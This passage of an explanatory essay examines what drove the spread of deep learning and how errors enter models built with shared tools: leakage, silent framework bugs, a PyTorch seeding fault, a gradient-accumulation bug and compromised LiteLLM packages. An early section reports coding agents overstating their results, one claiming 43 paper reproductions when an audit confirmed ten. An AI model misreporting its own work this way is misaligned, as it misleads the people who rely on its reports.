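The gap could narrow as agents take over more of the later steps. The figure for releases also leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot release software themselves. The study covers software of all kinds by people who could already program, so it doesn't show how many newcomers finished a neural network. Its results are still a reason not to count new repositories as working products. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

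### What the builder still has to know

Even when no one writes code, someone has to decide what the model should predict and which mistakes matter most. In *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (2026), a classifier built without code had an average precision of 0.987 out of a possible 1. It correctly cleared 97% of the X-rays without a fracture but missed about 23% of those with one. Lowering the cut-off for flagging a fracture would catch more of them but also send more healthy people for further checks. The right balance depends on what a missed fracture does to a patient, which a doctor can judge better than a programmer.

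The builder also has to judge whether the result is true, and the agent's own opinion is a poor guide. In Nadgir's repeated tests, agents gave the right answer 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong. Salunkhe's agents were often too confident. Their most common error, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write a method and never check any part of it against the paper. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, so most agents could have kept checking. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successful reproductions, but the audit confirmed only ten.

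## Did the tools cause the spread?

Between 2010 and 2020, neural networks became much easier to build, and many more people built them. Better tools may have caused the spread, but deep learning's success also attracted money to build better tools. Faster graphics cards, larger datasets, AlexNet's win and heavy investment also came within a few years of each other. To separate these causes, we need evidence about timing and, ideally, a case in which the tools changed and little else did.

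### More projects and shorter programs

GitHub provides the most direct count of what people built. In January 2021, a search of its more than 160 million repositories for "deep learning", "deeplearning" or "deep-learning" found 605,403. In a random sample of 317,428 of these, all but 37,915 were forks, which are copies of other people's repositories.

In this sample, the number of new projects grew only slightly from 2013 to the end of 2015, then increased steeply until 2018. Python's share rose over much of the same period and ended above 85%. The median Python project had about 3,700 lines of code in 2016, 1,200 at the end of 2017 and 600 at the end of 2020.

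We would expect shorter programs if frameworks were doing work that people used to do by hand, but the median length could fall just as far without anyone's work getting easier. Suppose that in 2016 there were 100 research projects of 3,700 lines each. By 2020, those projects are unchanged, but students have uploaded 150 course exercises of 600 lines each, so the median drops from 3,700 to 600. Universities and websites began teaching deep learning to large classes in these years, so exercises probably explain part of the fall. They are also a form of spread, since a student who trains a digit classifier has built a working network, but they don't show that research or commercial projects became easier.

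The search for "deep learning" may also have missed early projects, because someone who trained a network in 2013 might have described the work as "neural networks" or "computer vision". As "deep learning" became fashionable, more people used the phrase, including for work they would have done anyway. GitHub was also growing. A fairer test would compare deep learning with a kind of software that gained no important new framework around 2015, but the sample covers only deep learning.

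The frameworks' release dates match the drop in program length only loosely. Keras and TensorFlow both came out in 2015, but the median program grew longer until 2016 and shortened sharply only at the end of that year, soon after PyTorch appeared. People need time to learn a framework and finish a project with it, so a delay of a year is plausible. But the length of the delay is unknown, so almost any event between 2012 and 2016 could have caused the drop.

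Removing forks, which made up 88% of the sample, makes sense for counting original work, but it also discards evidence of reuse. Some fork owners must have trained a copied network on their own data and got something useful without writing much code, which is how shared code should lower the skill barrier. Others made a copy and never opened the files, and the counts can't distinguish between the two groups.

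### TensorFlow's release as a natural experiment

In *Engineering value*, the economist Daniel Rock (2022) treats Google's release of TensorFlow on 9 November 2015 as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that affects some companies more than others, much as if a researcher had arranged it. The release changed the tools suddenly, and other companies had little chance to prepare because few people had expected Google to give away software so central to its business.

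Rock starts with a worker who is deciding whether to learn deep learning. Let c be the cost of learning it and θ the worker's ability. The cost to this particular worker is c/θ, so someone twice as able needs half the effort. The worker learns the skill if

wage premium > c/θ

where the wage premium is the extra pay that the skill brings. If the premium is 10 and c is 20, people with an ability above 2 will learn it. If a new tool cuts c to 10, the threshold falls to 1. Suppose ability is spread evenly between 0 and 4. The share of workers who learn then rises from a half to three quarters. The extra supply should also push pay down. If the premium fell to 8, the threshold would settle at 1.25, and about 69% would learn.

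Employers gain more from this if they have already paid for things that are useful only with skilled staff, such as well-organised data or a business process built around predictions. They made those investments when they expected such staff to be scarce and expensive. Rock compares the change to refinancing, because the investment stays the same while the cost of running it falls. Investors should therefore value these companies more highly straight away, before they hire anyone. Other companies would have to make the investments first.

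To find out which companies had made them, Rock used LinkedIn, where people list their jobs and skills. The data included more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records. He counted the AI skills listed by employees of each public company except Google in every quarter from 2014 to 2017, and matched the counts with the company's financial records.

His method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. Imagine two companies that are each worth $10 billion before the release. A year later, the one with AI staff is worth $13 billion and the one without is worth $11 billion. Whatever lifted the whole market presumably added $1 billion to both, so the method credits the other $2 billion to the release. This is right only if the two companies would otherwise have grown equally. In simplified form, Rock's equation is

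market value = a · AI skills + b · (AI skills × after) + company + quarter + other factors

"After" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, so b measures how much more the market valued AI skills afterwards. The company term accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the quarter term accounts for changes that affect every company. The other factors include assets, employees' education and other technical skills.

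After the release, having 1% more AI skill entries (such as 101 instead of 100) was associated with about $11 million more in market value. Estimates ranged from $7.2 million to $11.2 million across versions of the equation. The standard error of the highest estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $2.6 million to $19.8 million, so the direction of the association is clearer than its size.

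Rock checked whether investors had simply come to prefer companies with technical staff by looking at placebo skills, which TensorFlow should not have affected much. These included linear regression, management, advertising and A/B testing, in which a company shows different customers two versions of something to see which works better. Deep learning skills jumped in value when TensorFlow came out, and none of the placebo skills did. But linear regression and A/B testing did become slightly more valuable, and the estimates for deep learning before the release were very imprecise. Rock allows that the jump for deep learning might be noise.

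The effect was also concentrated in a few companies. When Rock left out the fifth of companies with the most AI skills, the estimate fell to about $3 million and was only weakly statistically significant. In another test, he compared companies that had AI staff with weighted mixtures of companies that had none, choosing the weights so that their market values had moved alike before the release. The estimated gain was $1.6 billion for each of the 605 companies with any AI skills and $14.3 billion for each of the 60 with deep learning skills. With only 60 companies, a few very large ones whose shares rose for other reasons could account for much of the larger figure.

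Other events could have had the same effect. Rock's data are quarterly, and in December 2015 Microsoft researchers published ResNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Either could have made investors keener on companies with AI staff. Rock admits he can't be certain TensorFlow was the cause. He argues that his result needs only a sudden increase in the supply of talent around that time, whatever the source.

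Market value also reflects what investors expected, not how many models people built. Rock found no reliable link between AI skills and productivity within companies in these years. His closest evidence about the people building models is that, from late 2015, LinkedIn members added deep learning to their profiles much faster than before. Google searches for "deep learning" rose at about the same time. No doubt some of the LinkedIn members had learned TensorFlow, and others added the term because employers were looking for it.

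### Cheaper to learn, or better paid?

Rock's inequality also shows why the number of learners can't tell us whether the tools caused the spread. The threshold is c divided by the wage premium, so halving the cost of learning has the same effect as doubling the premium. With the earlier cost of 20 and premium of 10, the threshold is 2. If AlexNet's success leads companies to offer a premium of 20, the threshold falls to 1 without any new tool. If the cost of learning also halves, it falls to 0.5.

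Pay can help show whether easier tools or demand was the main cause. If it was easier tools, the growing supply of builders should have pushed their pay premium down, whereas demand should have pushed it up. Rock had no detailed data on pay, but he cites reports of top AI scientists earning more than $1 million a year by 2018. He also cites figures showing that the share of job advertisements related to machine learning grew from 0.1% in 2013 to 0.5% in 2020.

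Demand therefore rose strongly while the tools were improving. But the salaries of a few stars give little evidence about ordinary programmers, and TensorFlow did least to replace the stars' skills. A framework makes it easy to train a standard network, but not to invent a better one. The pay premium for basic skills quite possibly fell while the premium for rare ones rose.

### Shared data, shared code and competitions

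Stanford statistician David Donoho thinks frameworks are only part of a larger change. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to the combination of shared data, shared code that others can rerun, and open competitions. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility" because a researcher can repeat someone else's experiment with a few clicks or a single line of code.

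Suppose a public ranking shows that the best program identifies 80.0% of the images in a test set. A researcher downloads that program and its data, confirms the score, changes one layer and gets 80.4%. She publishes her version, and the next person starts from there. Without the shared code, each newcomer might spend months getting back to 80.0%, and if the data weren't shared too, nobody could tell whether 80.4% was an improvement. Donoho thinks the competition to raise a single number draws in people who would otherwise pay no attention.

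He gives examples of fields that lack one part. The video company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It supplied the data and ranked the entries, but entrants could keep their code private, so others couldn't easily build on it. Researchers who predict hospital patients' outcomes may share their methods, but privacy rules often stop them from sharing the patients' records.

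Donoho even argues that deep learning was replaceable. He thinks that if it had not broken through in 2012, some other method would have received the money and attention and improved in much the same way. Competitions had brought large gains in recognising speech, faces and fingerprints before deep learning took over. He also cites later work on a different design that could have matched AlexNet's improvement, but researchers found that design with the benefit of hindsight. Nobody can now test whether it would have kept improving for ten years as deep learning did.

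Donoho's best example of a tool spreading because it was easy to use is Seurat, a software package for studying which genes are active in individual cells. When he first discussed it with a biologist he worked with, they wondered whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, the biologist returned from a conference where everybody was using it and said that nobody would take their results seriously without it. Competing packages existed, and Donoho concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to run, first on the supplied data and then on one's own. This is only one person's account, and it concerns which tool biologists chose. They were going to analyse their cells anyway, so it doesn't show that an easy tool brings new people into a field.

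*Harvard Data Science Review* published the essay with 16 replies, several of them doubtful. In one, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, the Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) notes that people usually credit new algorithms, big data and fast parallel computing. He agrees that sharing sped things up, but thinks some of the ideas it spread would have come along anyway. He also warns that a result can be easy to reproduce and still be poor science. A professor may supervise many students who each need several breakthroughs a year, and one way to produce them is to tune a method to a particular problem and leave the tuning out of the paper.

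Competitions can hide this kind of tuning. Jessica Hullman, quoted in Gelman (2024), *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, agrees with much of Donoho's case but asks how much of the apparent progress comes from fitting methods to the standard tests. She had just seen a graph showing that networks' guaranteed resistance to deliberately altered inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reviews similar complaints, including that fixed tests narrow what researchers try, but still credits the tests with driving progress. Coding agents now win medals in most of MLE-bench's contests, so overfitting can't account for all the progress, though it is still a reason to doubt small gains on a single test.

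In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), Benjamin Recht, who also wrote one of the 16 replies, shares Donoho's view that open data, rerunnable code and competition made machine learning thrive. He complains that people in the field would rather devise more statistical tests than find out why the practice works so well. The explanation is therefore popular among people who know the field, but few of them have tested it.

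Protein research offers a rough test of Donoho's argument. Since 1994, scientists have competed in CASP, a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Donoho says it has rigorously followed all of his principles. Its results improved gradually for many years, then jumped when DeepMind entered with what he calls "overwhelming computational resources". This suggests that sharing and competition can produce steady progress for decades without a leap. In Donoho's favour, DeepMind trained its program on protein structures that other scientists had made public, and for much of CASP's history rerunning a rival's code took far more than a few clicks.

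Timing is a more serious problem for Donoho's account. Few papers at the leading AI conferences linked to their code in 2014, when deep learning had already won over much of the field. Large-scale code sharing came too late to start the boom, though it could have sped it up. Donoho also tries to explain why researchers made progress so quickly, not why so many other people began building networks. Better results give outsiders a reason to join in, but a field can advance quickly with only a few thousand experts.

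### Graphics cards, data, ImageNet and money

The other candidate causes can be tested against the same dates:

| Change | When | Why it can't explain the spread alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards that are easier to program | 2007 | Deep learning projects on GitHub multiplied only from 2016 |
| ImageNet's large collection of photographs | 2009 | It was available for three years before AlexNet |
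| AlexNet's win | 2012 | New projects rose only slightly from 2013 to 2015 |
| The first free frameworks with graphics-card support | 2010 (Theano), 2013 (Caffe) | The same slow growth followed |
| Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch | 2015–2016 | The field already had results, money and jobs to offer |

Graphics cards were essential, because no improvement in the programming language could have replaced their speed. Large datasets were nearly as important for networks with millions of parameters. But both mainly helped people who already knew how to build a network. In 2010, a biologist with a fast graphics card and a million photographs would still have needed someone to write the code that ran on the card.

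AlexNet's result in the 2012 ImageNet contest gave people a reason to learn deep learning. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Companies then began hiring the field's leading researchers and paying for much larger experiments. Donoho estimates that they went on to employ thousands of highly paid staff and spend billions of dollars on computing. Some of their investment paid for TensorFlow and PyTorch, so money and tools are not fully separate explanations.

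Free tools alone don't seem to have been enough. The early frameworks Theano and Caffe were free, but neither set off anything like the growth that began in 2016. A likely reason is that they were still hard to install and learn. Rock describes TensorFlow as more stable and simpler than Theano, Caffe or Torch, and it had a very large company's name and engineers behind it. The growth may also have come later because news of the ImageNet results took a few years to reach students, course designers and managers.

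There may have been no turning point. If 100 people started deep learning projects in 2012, and the number doubled every year because each person interested one other, there would be 800 new projects in 2015 and 6,400 in 2018. On a chart, the line would look flat until 2015 and then shoot up, although the growth rate never changed. The curve for deep learning projects on GitHub could have a similar shape, in which case TensorFlow's release coincided with the steep part by chance.

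The most plausible explanation is that graphics cards, large datasets and AlexNet made deep learning worth learning, and better frameworks let many more people do so. Without the frameworks, the boom would probably still have happened among specialists and in companies rich enough to hire them. Hobbyists, students and physicians seem much less likely to have joined it, because none of the other changes removed the need to derive gradients or program a graphics card. This argument rests mainly on what the tools do, since none of the statistical evidence isolates their effect.

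### Why some fields took it up sooner

If the tools mattered, people outside computer science should have gained the most from them, since they had the least training in calculus and graphics-card programming. Radiology fits this expectation. In Lee and colleagues' survey of its leading journals, deep learning studies were almost as common as those that used regression, a method doctors have known for generations. In geophysics, a survey in 2000 dismissed neural networks, but by 2020 they were common enough for a long review. Counts of papers, like counts of repositories, may be inflated by authors who start using a fashionable term for work they were already doing. But relabelling doesn't explain radiology studies that train deep networks on scans.

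Uptake varied by industry, and the tools can't explain why, since anyone can download TensorFlow for free. Rock found that AI skills at the end of 2017 were much more common in information, finance, scientific services and advanced manufacturing than in construction, transport, hotels and restaurants. The first group had more digital data and more problems that prediction could help with. It also already employed more programmers, who found the new tools easier to learn.

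Deep learning has helped some sciences more than others for similar reasons. Protein researchers had a clearly defined problem, a large public collection of solved examples and an agreed way to score the answers. Brain researchers have had the same free frameworks for a decade, but *Human brain mapping at the singularity* still describes important advances from AI models as a hope. It also argues that AI is only part of what data-driven research can offer brain researchers.

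Even free data may be less useful than it looks. A reader who commented on Gelman's blog had followed Kaggle's competitions from the beginning and found them less interesting over time, because many companies hid what their data meant by giving columns names such as "Var1" to "Var400". A contestant can still train an accurate model on such data, but can't use knowledge of the subject to notice that something is wrong. The reader also thought Donoho was naive about the strong commercial and legal reasons not to share data, especially medical and educational records.

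### What still takes money

As deep learning came to require less skill, the best models became more expensive to build. In 2012, a graduate student could train the world's best image network on two gaming graphics cards. According to Donoho, by 2023 the large companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing for language models, and he expected that to reach billions soon. He said this was far beyond any university laboratory's budget.

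Some arithmetic shows how large the gap is. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text, that is

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² operations

Assume that a data-centre graphics card manages 400 trillion operations a second, that renting it costs $2 an hour, and that any number of cards can share the work perfectly. The table compares this model with one that has 400 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens:

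| | 7 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8.4 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Time on 8 cards | 10 months | 356 years |
| Time on 10,000 cards | 6 hours | 104 days |
| Rent | $117,000 | $50 million |

A well-funded university group could just about afford to train the smaller model, but not the larger one, even if its members knew exactly how. These figures cover only a single successful run, and developers usually need many smaller experiments first. Developers can write both models in similar PyTorch code, but training the larger one also requires engineers with the rare skill of keeping thousands of cards working together.

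Downloadable models let universities and individuals avoid most of the cost of training, if they are content to adapt a model somebody else has trained. Individual users' models have gained a much larger share of downloads on Hugging Face, but universities' models have not. Download counts include many small models that anyone could train, so they understate companies' dominance among the largest models.

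Donoho expected the companies' advantage to be temporary. He pointed out that each improvement in accuracy required a much larger increase in computing than the last, and argued that costs could not grow another hundredfold or thousandfold in the following decade. Researchers who shared their work would then catch up. Three years later, the best downloadable models trail the closed ones by only a few months, which partly supports him. But these models come from companies such as Moonshot AI and Amazon, so other companies have done most of the catching up.

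## How mistakes enter models built with shared tools

A framework stops a program that tries to combine matrices of incompatible sizes, but it doesn't check whether the builder tested the network fairly. A builder can therefore get a wrong result from tools that work correctly. The tools can also contain faults, and because many people use the same few libraries, one fault can affect thousands of models.

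### A near-perfect score on random numbers

Data leakage happens when information that a model would not have in use reaches it during training or selection. This leakage makes the model's test score too good. A simulation in a standard statistics textbook shows how easily leakage can happen.

The simulated data can be thought of as 50 patients, half of them ill, with 5,000 measurements for each. The measurements are random numbers unrelated to illness, so no method can do better than a coin toss on new patients. The builder first picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with illness, then uses them in a simple classifier that gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar other patient. The builder tests the classifier with cross-validation, which means dividing the patients into, say, five groups, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until every group has been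 used as the test. Over 50 runs of the simulation, this gave an average error rate of 3%, although the true rate is 50%.

The mistake was to pick the measurements before dividing the patients. Among 5,000 columns of random numbers, some match the diagnoses by chance. With 50 patients, a random column typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with illness, in one direction or the other, but the 100 strongest correlations are about 0.3 or more. The builder chose those columns using all 50 patients, so the chance match also holds in the test group. In a random group of ten patients, the chosen columns still had an average correlation of 0.28 with illness. If the builder picks the columns again in each round, using only the four training groups, the average correlation in the test group is about zero.

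In scikit-learn, a free Python library for statistical models, the wrong and right versions are about equally short:

```
X = np.random.normal(size=(50, 5000))     # random numbers
y = np.repeat([0, 1], 25)                 # 25 healthy, 25 ill

# Wrong: picks the columns using all 50 patients
best = SelectKBest(k=100).fit_transform(X, y)
cross_val_score(KNeighborsClassifier(1), best, y)

# Right: picks the columns again in every round
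model = make_pipeline(SelectKBest(k=100), KNeighborsClassifier(1))
cross_val_score(model, X, y)
```

Both versions run without a warning, but the wrong one gives an accuracy close to 100%, while the right one gives about 50% on average. Some selection before the split is harmless. For example, a builder could keep the 1,000 columns that vary most, because that choice doesn't use the diagnoses.

Researchers have made the same mistake with real data. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes analyses that Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined in 2002, which had fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 measurements. The original method gave error rates very close to zero, but the rates were 15–20% higher on samples not used in the selection. In one case the faulty method still gave an error rate of zero after the labels were scrambled.

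Cross-validation works on average even with so many measurements, although some people conclude that it can't. The textbook describes a test with 20 samples and 500 random columns that repeats every step of the method in each round. The average error rate is about 50%, which is correct for random data, but it varies considerably from one dataset to the next. Someone building a model with data from 20 patients can therefore get a misleadingly good score by luck, even without leakage.

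People who train deep networks seldom pick columns, but their data can leak in other ways. Suppose the botanist's 1,000 orchid photographs show 200 plants, with five pictures of each. The botanist, or a coding agent, sets aside 200 photographs at random for testing. Each test photograph has about a 99.8% chance of showing a plant that also appears in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising individual plants, or even their flowerpots, but do badly on plants it has never seen. The botanist can avoid this by setting aside all the pictures of 40 plants. An agent given only a folder of files may be unable to tell which pictures show the same plant.

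### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They have kept adding to the list. In the version of May 2024, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, 41 reviews and critiques from 30 fields cover 648 affected papers. These are some of the larger reviews:

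| Field | Year of review | Papers examined | Papers with errors | One of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2023 | 171 | 156 | Used information the model should not have had |
| Neuroimaging | 2021 | 122 | 18 | Related data in training and test sets |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 100 | 53 | No separate test set |
| Clinical epidemiology | 2019 | 71 | 48 | Picked measurements before splitting the data |
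| Radiology | 2021 | 62 | 16 | The same scans in training and test sets |
| Software engineering | 2018 | 58 | 11 | Used later data to predict earlier events |
| Radiology | 2022 | 50 | 39 | Prepared training and test data together |
| Computer security | 2022 | 30 | 22 | No separate test set |

Twenty of the 41 entries state how many papers the reviewers examined. Those reviews found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%, and 11 of them found errors in more than half the papers they examined. These figures don't give the rate for science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors, and researchers are more likely to check a field in which they suspect problems. The review of legal papers accounts for almost a quarter of the 648 affected papers. The rise from 294 to 648 is partly due to more checking.

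The 2021 radiology review by Roberts and colleagues covered 62 studies of models that interpret chest scans of COVID-19 patients. Of the 16 with errors, some had no separate test set, some had the same scans in both the training and test sets, and some used unrepresentative samples. Public data can make duplicates more likely because two collections may contain the same scan. If a builder merges the collections and then splits them at random, one copy can end up in the training set and the other in the test set. An unrepresentative sample can be just as misleading. If all the healthy scans come from children and all the COVID-19 scans from adults, a network can get a perfect score by telling children from adults.

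Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 studies that predict civil wars and found leakage in four, all published in leading political science journals. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information from the test cases reached the model. Two others reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth included measurements that stood in for the outcome. All four papers reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better. According to Princeton University, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone, so the checks required the code and data.

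Kapoor partly blames the way people promote machine learning to scientists. Machine Learning Times quotes him as saying that machine learning is sold as a tool researchers can learn in a few hours and use by themselves. He compares this to expecting a chemist to learn to run a laboratory from an online course. He also says that peer reviewers don't have time to examine the models closely.

Easy tools didn't create the problem, though they may contribute to it. The oldest review on the list dates from 2001, before any of the main deep learning frameworks, and many of the papers used older statistical methods. But a person can now reach the testing stage without having studied statistics. In 2010, somebody who could derive a gradient by hand had probably also learned why a test set must stay separate.

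Convenient libraries may be one reason a paper and its code sometimes disagree. The blog post *The reality of accessible deep learning* points out that libraries set many details automatically, so researchers may believe they did one thing when their program did another.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", on which researchers argue point by point that their data could not have leaked. Filling it in could make a builder notice the repeated orchids. Researchers can still make false claims on the sheet, and outsiders can check the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* presents a checklist that also covers other kinds of error.

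### Silent bugs in the frameworks

A builder who keeps the data separate can still get a wrong result if the framework has a fault, and some faults don't stop the program with an error message. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, searched 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras in TensorFlow's GitHub repository for these silent bugs. They found 77 that users had reproduced and developers had later fixed.

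| Effect | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The average loss ignored the smaller size of the last batch |
| Wrong setting | 16 | The optimiser ignored a change in the learning rate |
| Wrong message | 15 | A progress bar printed hundreds of thousands of equals signs |
| Wrong saving or loading | 10 | Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after a user saved and reloaded a model |
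| Wrong shape of output | 6 | Keras reported the wrong dimensions for a user's own layer |
| Slow or wasteful running | 4 | Repeated testing took up to 25 times as long as in TensorFlow 1 |
| Wrong structure | 3 | Extra layers appeared in the model |

The learning-rate bug shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. A user trained a single number, starting at 1, with a learning rate of 0.1, and then set the rate to zero. The number should have stopped changing, but it kept falling, from 0.90 almost to zero, because the optimiser was still using the old rate. Most builders reduce the learning rate gradually, as Cireşan's team did, so they would probably have noticed only that training went worse than expected. They might then have spent days adjusting other settings.

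Some of the bugs, such as the equals signs, were harmless. But 13 of the wrong calculations and six of the saving and loading bugs were at the highest of the study's four severity levels, meaning they completely changed a model's results. Tambon and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers, who generally agreed that silent bugs have a serious impact.

Even experts can find these bugs hard to diagnose. Tambon and colleagues attribute the reloading bug to changed weights, but the program's output shows that the loss was still zero after reloading. Changed weights would probably have raised the loss, so the accuracy figure may have been wrong instead. A newcomer who saw the accuracy drop to 50% would probably have suspected their own code first.

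We can't tell from the 77 bugs how common silent bugs are. Somebody had to notice each one, report it and show that it wasn't a user's mistake, so the study leaves out every bug that nobody noticed. It also covers only one framework, at a time when its developers were making major changes for TensorFlow 2.

Software that connects a framework to another programming language can introduce errors. Li and colleagues mention that TensorFlow's C# version once gave different results from the Python version for the same trained model because it handled activation functions incorrectly. In their own tests, though, trained models kept their accuracy when moved between languages.

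### Random numbers that repeated

In April 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa pointed out a mistake that people using PyTorch and NumPy together had copied into many projects. It involved the random changes that builders make to training images, such as the rotations and distortions in Cireşan's digit reader.

A computer usually generates random numbers with a formula, and a starting value called the seed determines the whole sequence. Two programs with the same seed therefore get the same numbers. To keep the graphics card busy, PyTorch's data loader can start several worker processes that prepare images at the same time. On Linux, each worker began as a copy of the main program, including the state of NumPy's random number generator. Suppose a builder wrote this line to choose how far to rotate each image:

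```
angle = np.random.uniform(-15, 15)
```

With four workers, all four drew the same angles in the same order. If the first angle was 5.2 degrees, every worker rotated its first image by 5.2 degrees. New workers started on each pass through the data, and they drew the same list again unless the main program had used NumPy's generator in the meantime.

The damage depended on whether the loader shuffled the images between passes. If it didn't, each image got the same rotation every time, so the network trained on one fixed set of rotated images and lost most of the benefit of rotating them. If it did, an image usually got a different angle from the list on each pass, which preserved much of the benefit. The program gave no error in either case.

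According to the blog post *the quest for prng*, Pärnamaa analysed thousands of public projects and concluded that the vast majority of those with custom datasets had made this mistake. The post quotes Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, saying that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse", but argues that the behaviour is a feature, not a bug. NumPy and PyTorch were each working as designed, and builders could avoid the problem by giving each worker its own seed. However, a newcomer would have to know how an operating system copies a process before thinking to do this.

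PyTorch 1.9, released in June 2021, automatically gave each worker a different NumPy seed, so most builders could solve the problem by updating. The security company Trail of Bits also published *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, an automatic check that warns programmers who use NumPy's random numbers inside a PyTorch dataset. Trail of Bits rates the likely impact as low, which fits the idea that shuffling limited the damage in many projects.

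### An averaging mistake in language models

A fault in training software, corrected in October 2024, affected gradient accumulation, a way to train on a large batch of texts when the graphics card has room for only a few. The software processes the batch in pieces, adds up the gradients and then changes the weights once. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch together.

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss is the average over all the tokens. Suppose a batch has two pieces. One has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and the other has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is

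(10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1

The faulty software averaged each piece separately and then took the average of the two results:

(2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

The gradient was wrong in the same way. Each token should have had a weight of 1/100. Instead, each token in the short piece had a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long piece had a weight of 1/180, so a token in the short piece counted nine times as much. When all the pieces had the same number of tokens, the two methods agreed, which helps explain why simple tests didn't catch the fault.

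Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) explains how its developers, who make software for fine-tuning language models, traced an error in the way training loss was calculated. They trained on 16 texts per step, processing 1, 2, 4, 8 or all 16 at a time, and the reported loss was higher when they split the batch into more pieces. One popular theory was that rounding errors built up as the software added the gradients, but other researchers had found that more precise numbers made no difference. When Unsloth's developers removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched. The fix was to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide by that number.

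Their article also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which is not generally true. If the 10 tokens had an average loss of 1 and the 90 tokens an average loss of 2, the correct figure would be 1.9 and the faulty one would still be 1.5. Short texts may tend to have a higher loss per token because the model has less context, which could explain why the loss came out too high in Unsloth's tests.

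The mistake wasn't new, as one of the bugs in Tambon's study came from the same arithmetic. Given a batch of two examples with a mean loss of 10 and a batch of one example with a loss of 9, Keras reported an average loss of 9.5 instead of 9.67. That bug affected only the reported figure, whereas the one in 2024 also changed what the models learned.

It is unclear how much worse the fault made the models. Unsloth trained LoRA corrections with and without accumulation and found that the weights differed more as the number of pieces increased. This shows that the fault changed the models, but not that they gave worse answers. Unsloth also had an interest in drawing attention to the problem, since its software already had the fix.

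A researcher had reported the problem in 2021, so it lasted about three years in software that many people could inspect. Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth published its fix on 15 October and by 17 October was working with Hugging Face to correct the Transformers library. People who used the standard training command then only had to update their software.

Builders with custom loss functions had more to do. In a discussion on Hugging Face's site, *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee wrote that it was "not entirely clear" what the issue was, and asked whether a custom loss function had to do the division itself. A builder who guesses wrong can bring the fault back or divide twice. The counting also depends on the kind of model. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the software leaves out the first token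 of each text for an ordinary language model, since nothing comes before it to predict it from, so a text of 10 tokens counts as nine predictions. For some other kinds of model, it counts every label.

### Hijacked packages

A fault can also be deliberate. Programmers install most Python libraries from PyPI, a public repository, and installing one library can bring in dozens of others that it depends on. An attacker who gains control of a popular library can therefore run code on many people's computers. Few model builders read the code they install, and a beginner who did might not recognise an attack.

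Most malicious software on PyPI arrives as a new package, often with a name one typing mistake away from a popular one. In March 2026, attackers instead put malware into new versions of two genuine packages, telnyx and LiteLLM (PyPI, 2026). LiteLLM gives programs a common way to use language models from different companies. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). The number of victims would have been much smaller, because many of those downloads come from automatic systems and not all of them fetch the newest version. The malware collected passwords and access keys, which can let attackers into other systems.

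The malicious versions were removed from PyPI, and PyPI staff helped the packages' maintainers replace their access keys. Both projects then adopted Trusted Publishers, a scheme in which PyPI accepts new versions from a particular automated process, for example on GitHub, that gets a short-lived key each time. The maintainers no longer need a permanent key that somebody could steal.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen GitHub access tokens to submit and approve malicious packages on PyPI and on Docker, a service for sharing containers. Trusted Publishers can remove one weak point, but the project then depends more on the security of its GitHub accounts. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the new malware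 used a feature that runs code whenever Python starts, so it could affect users even if they didn't run any program that used LiteLLM.

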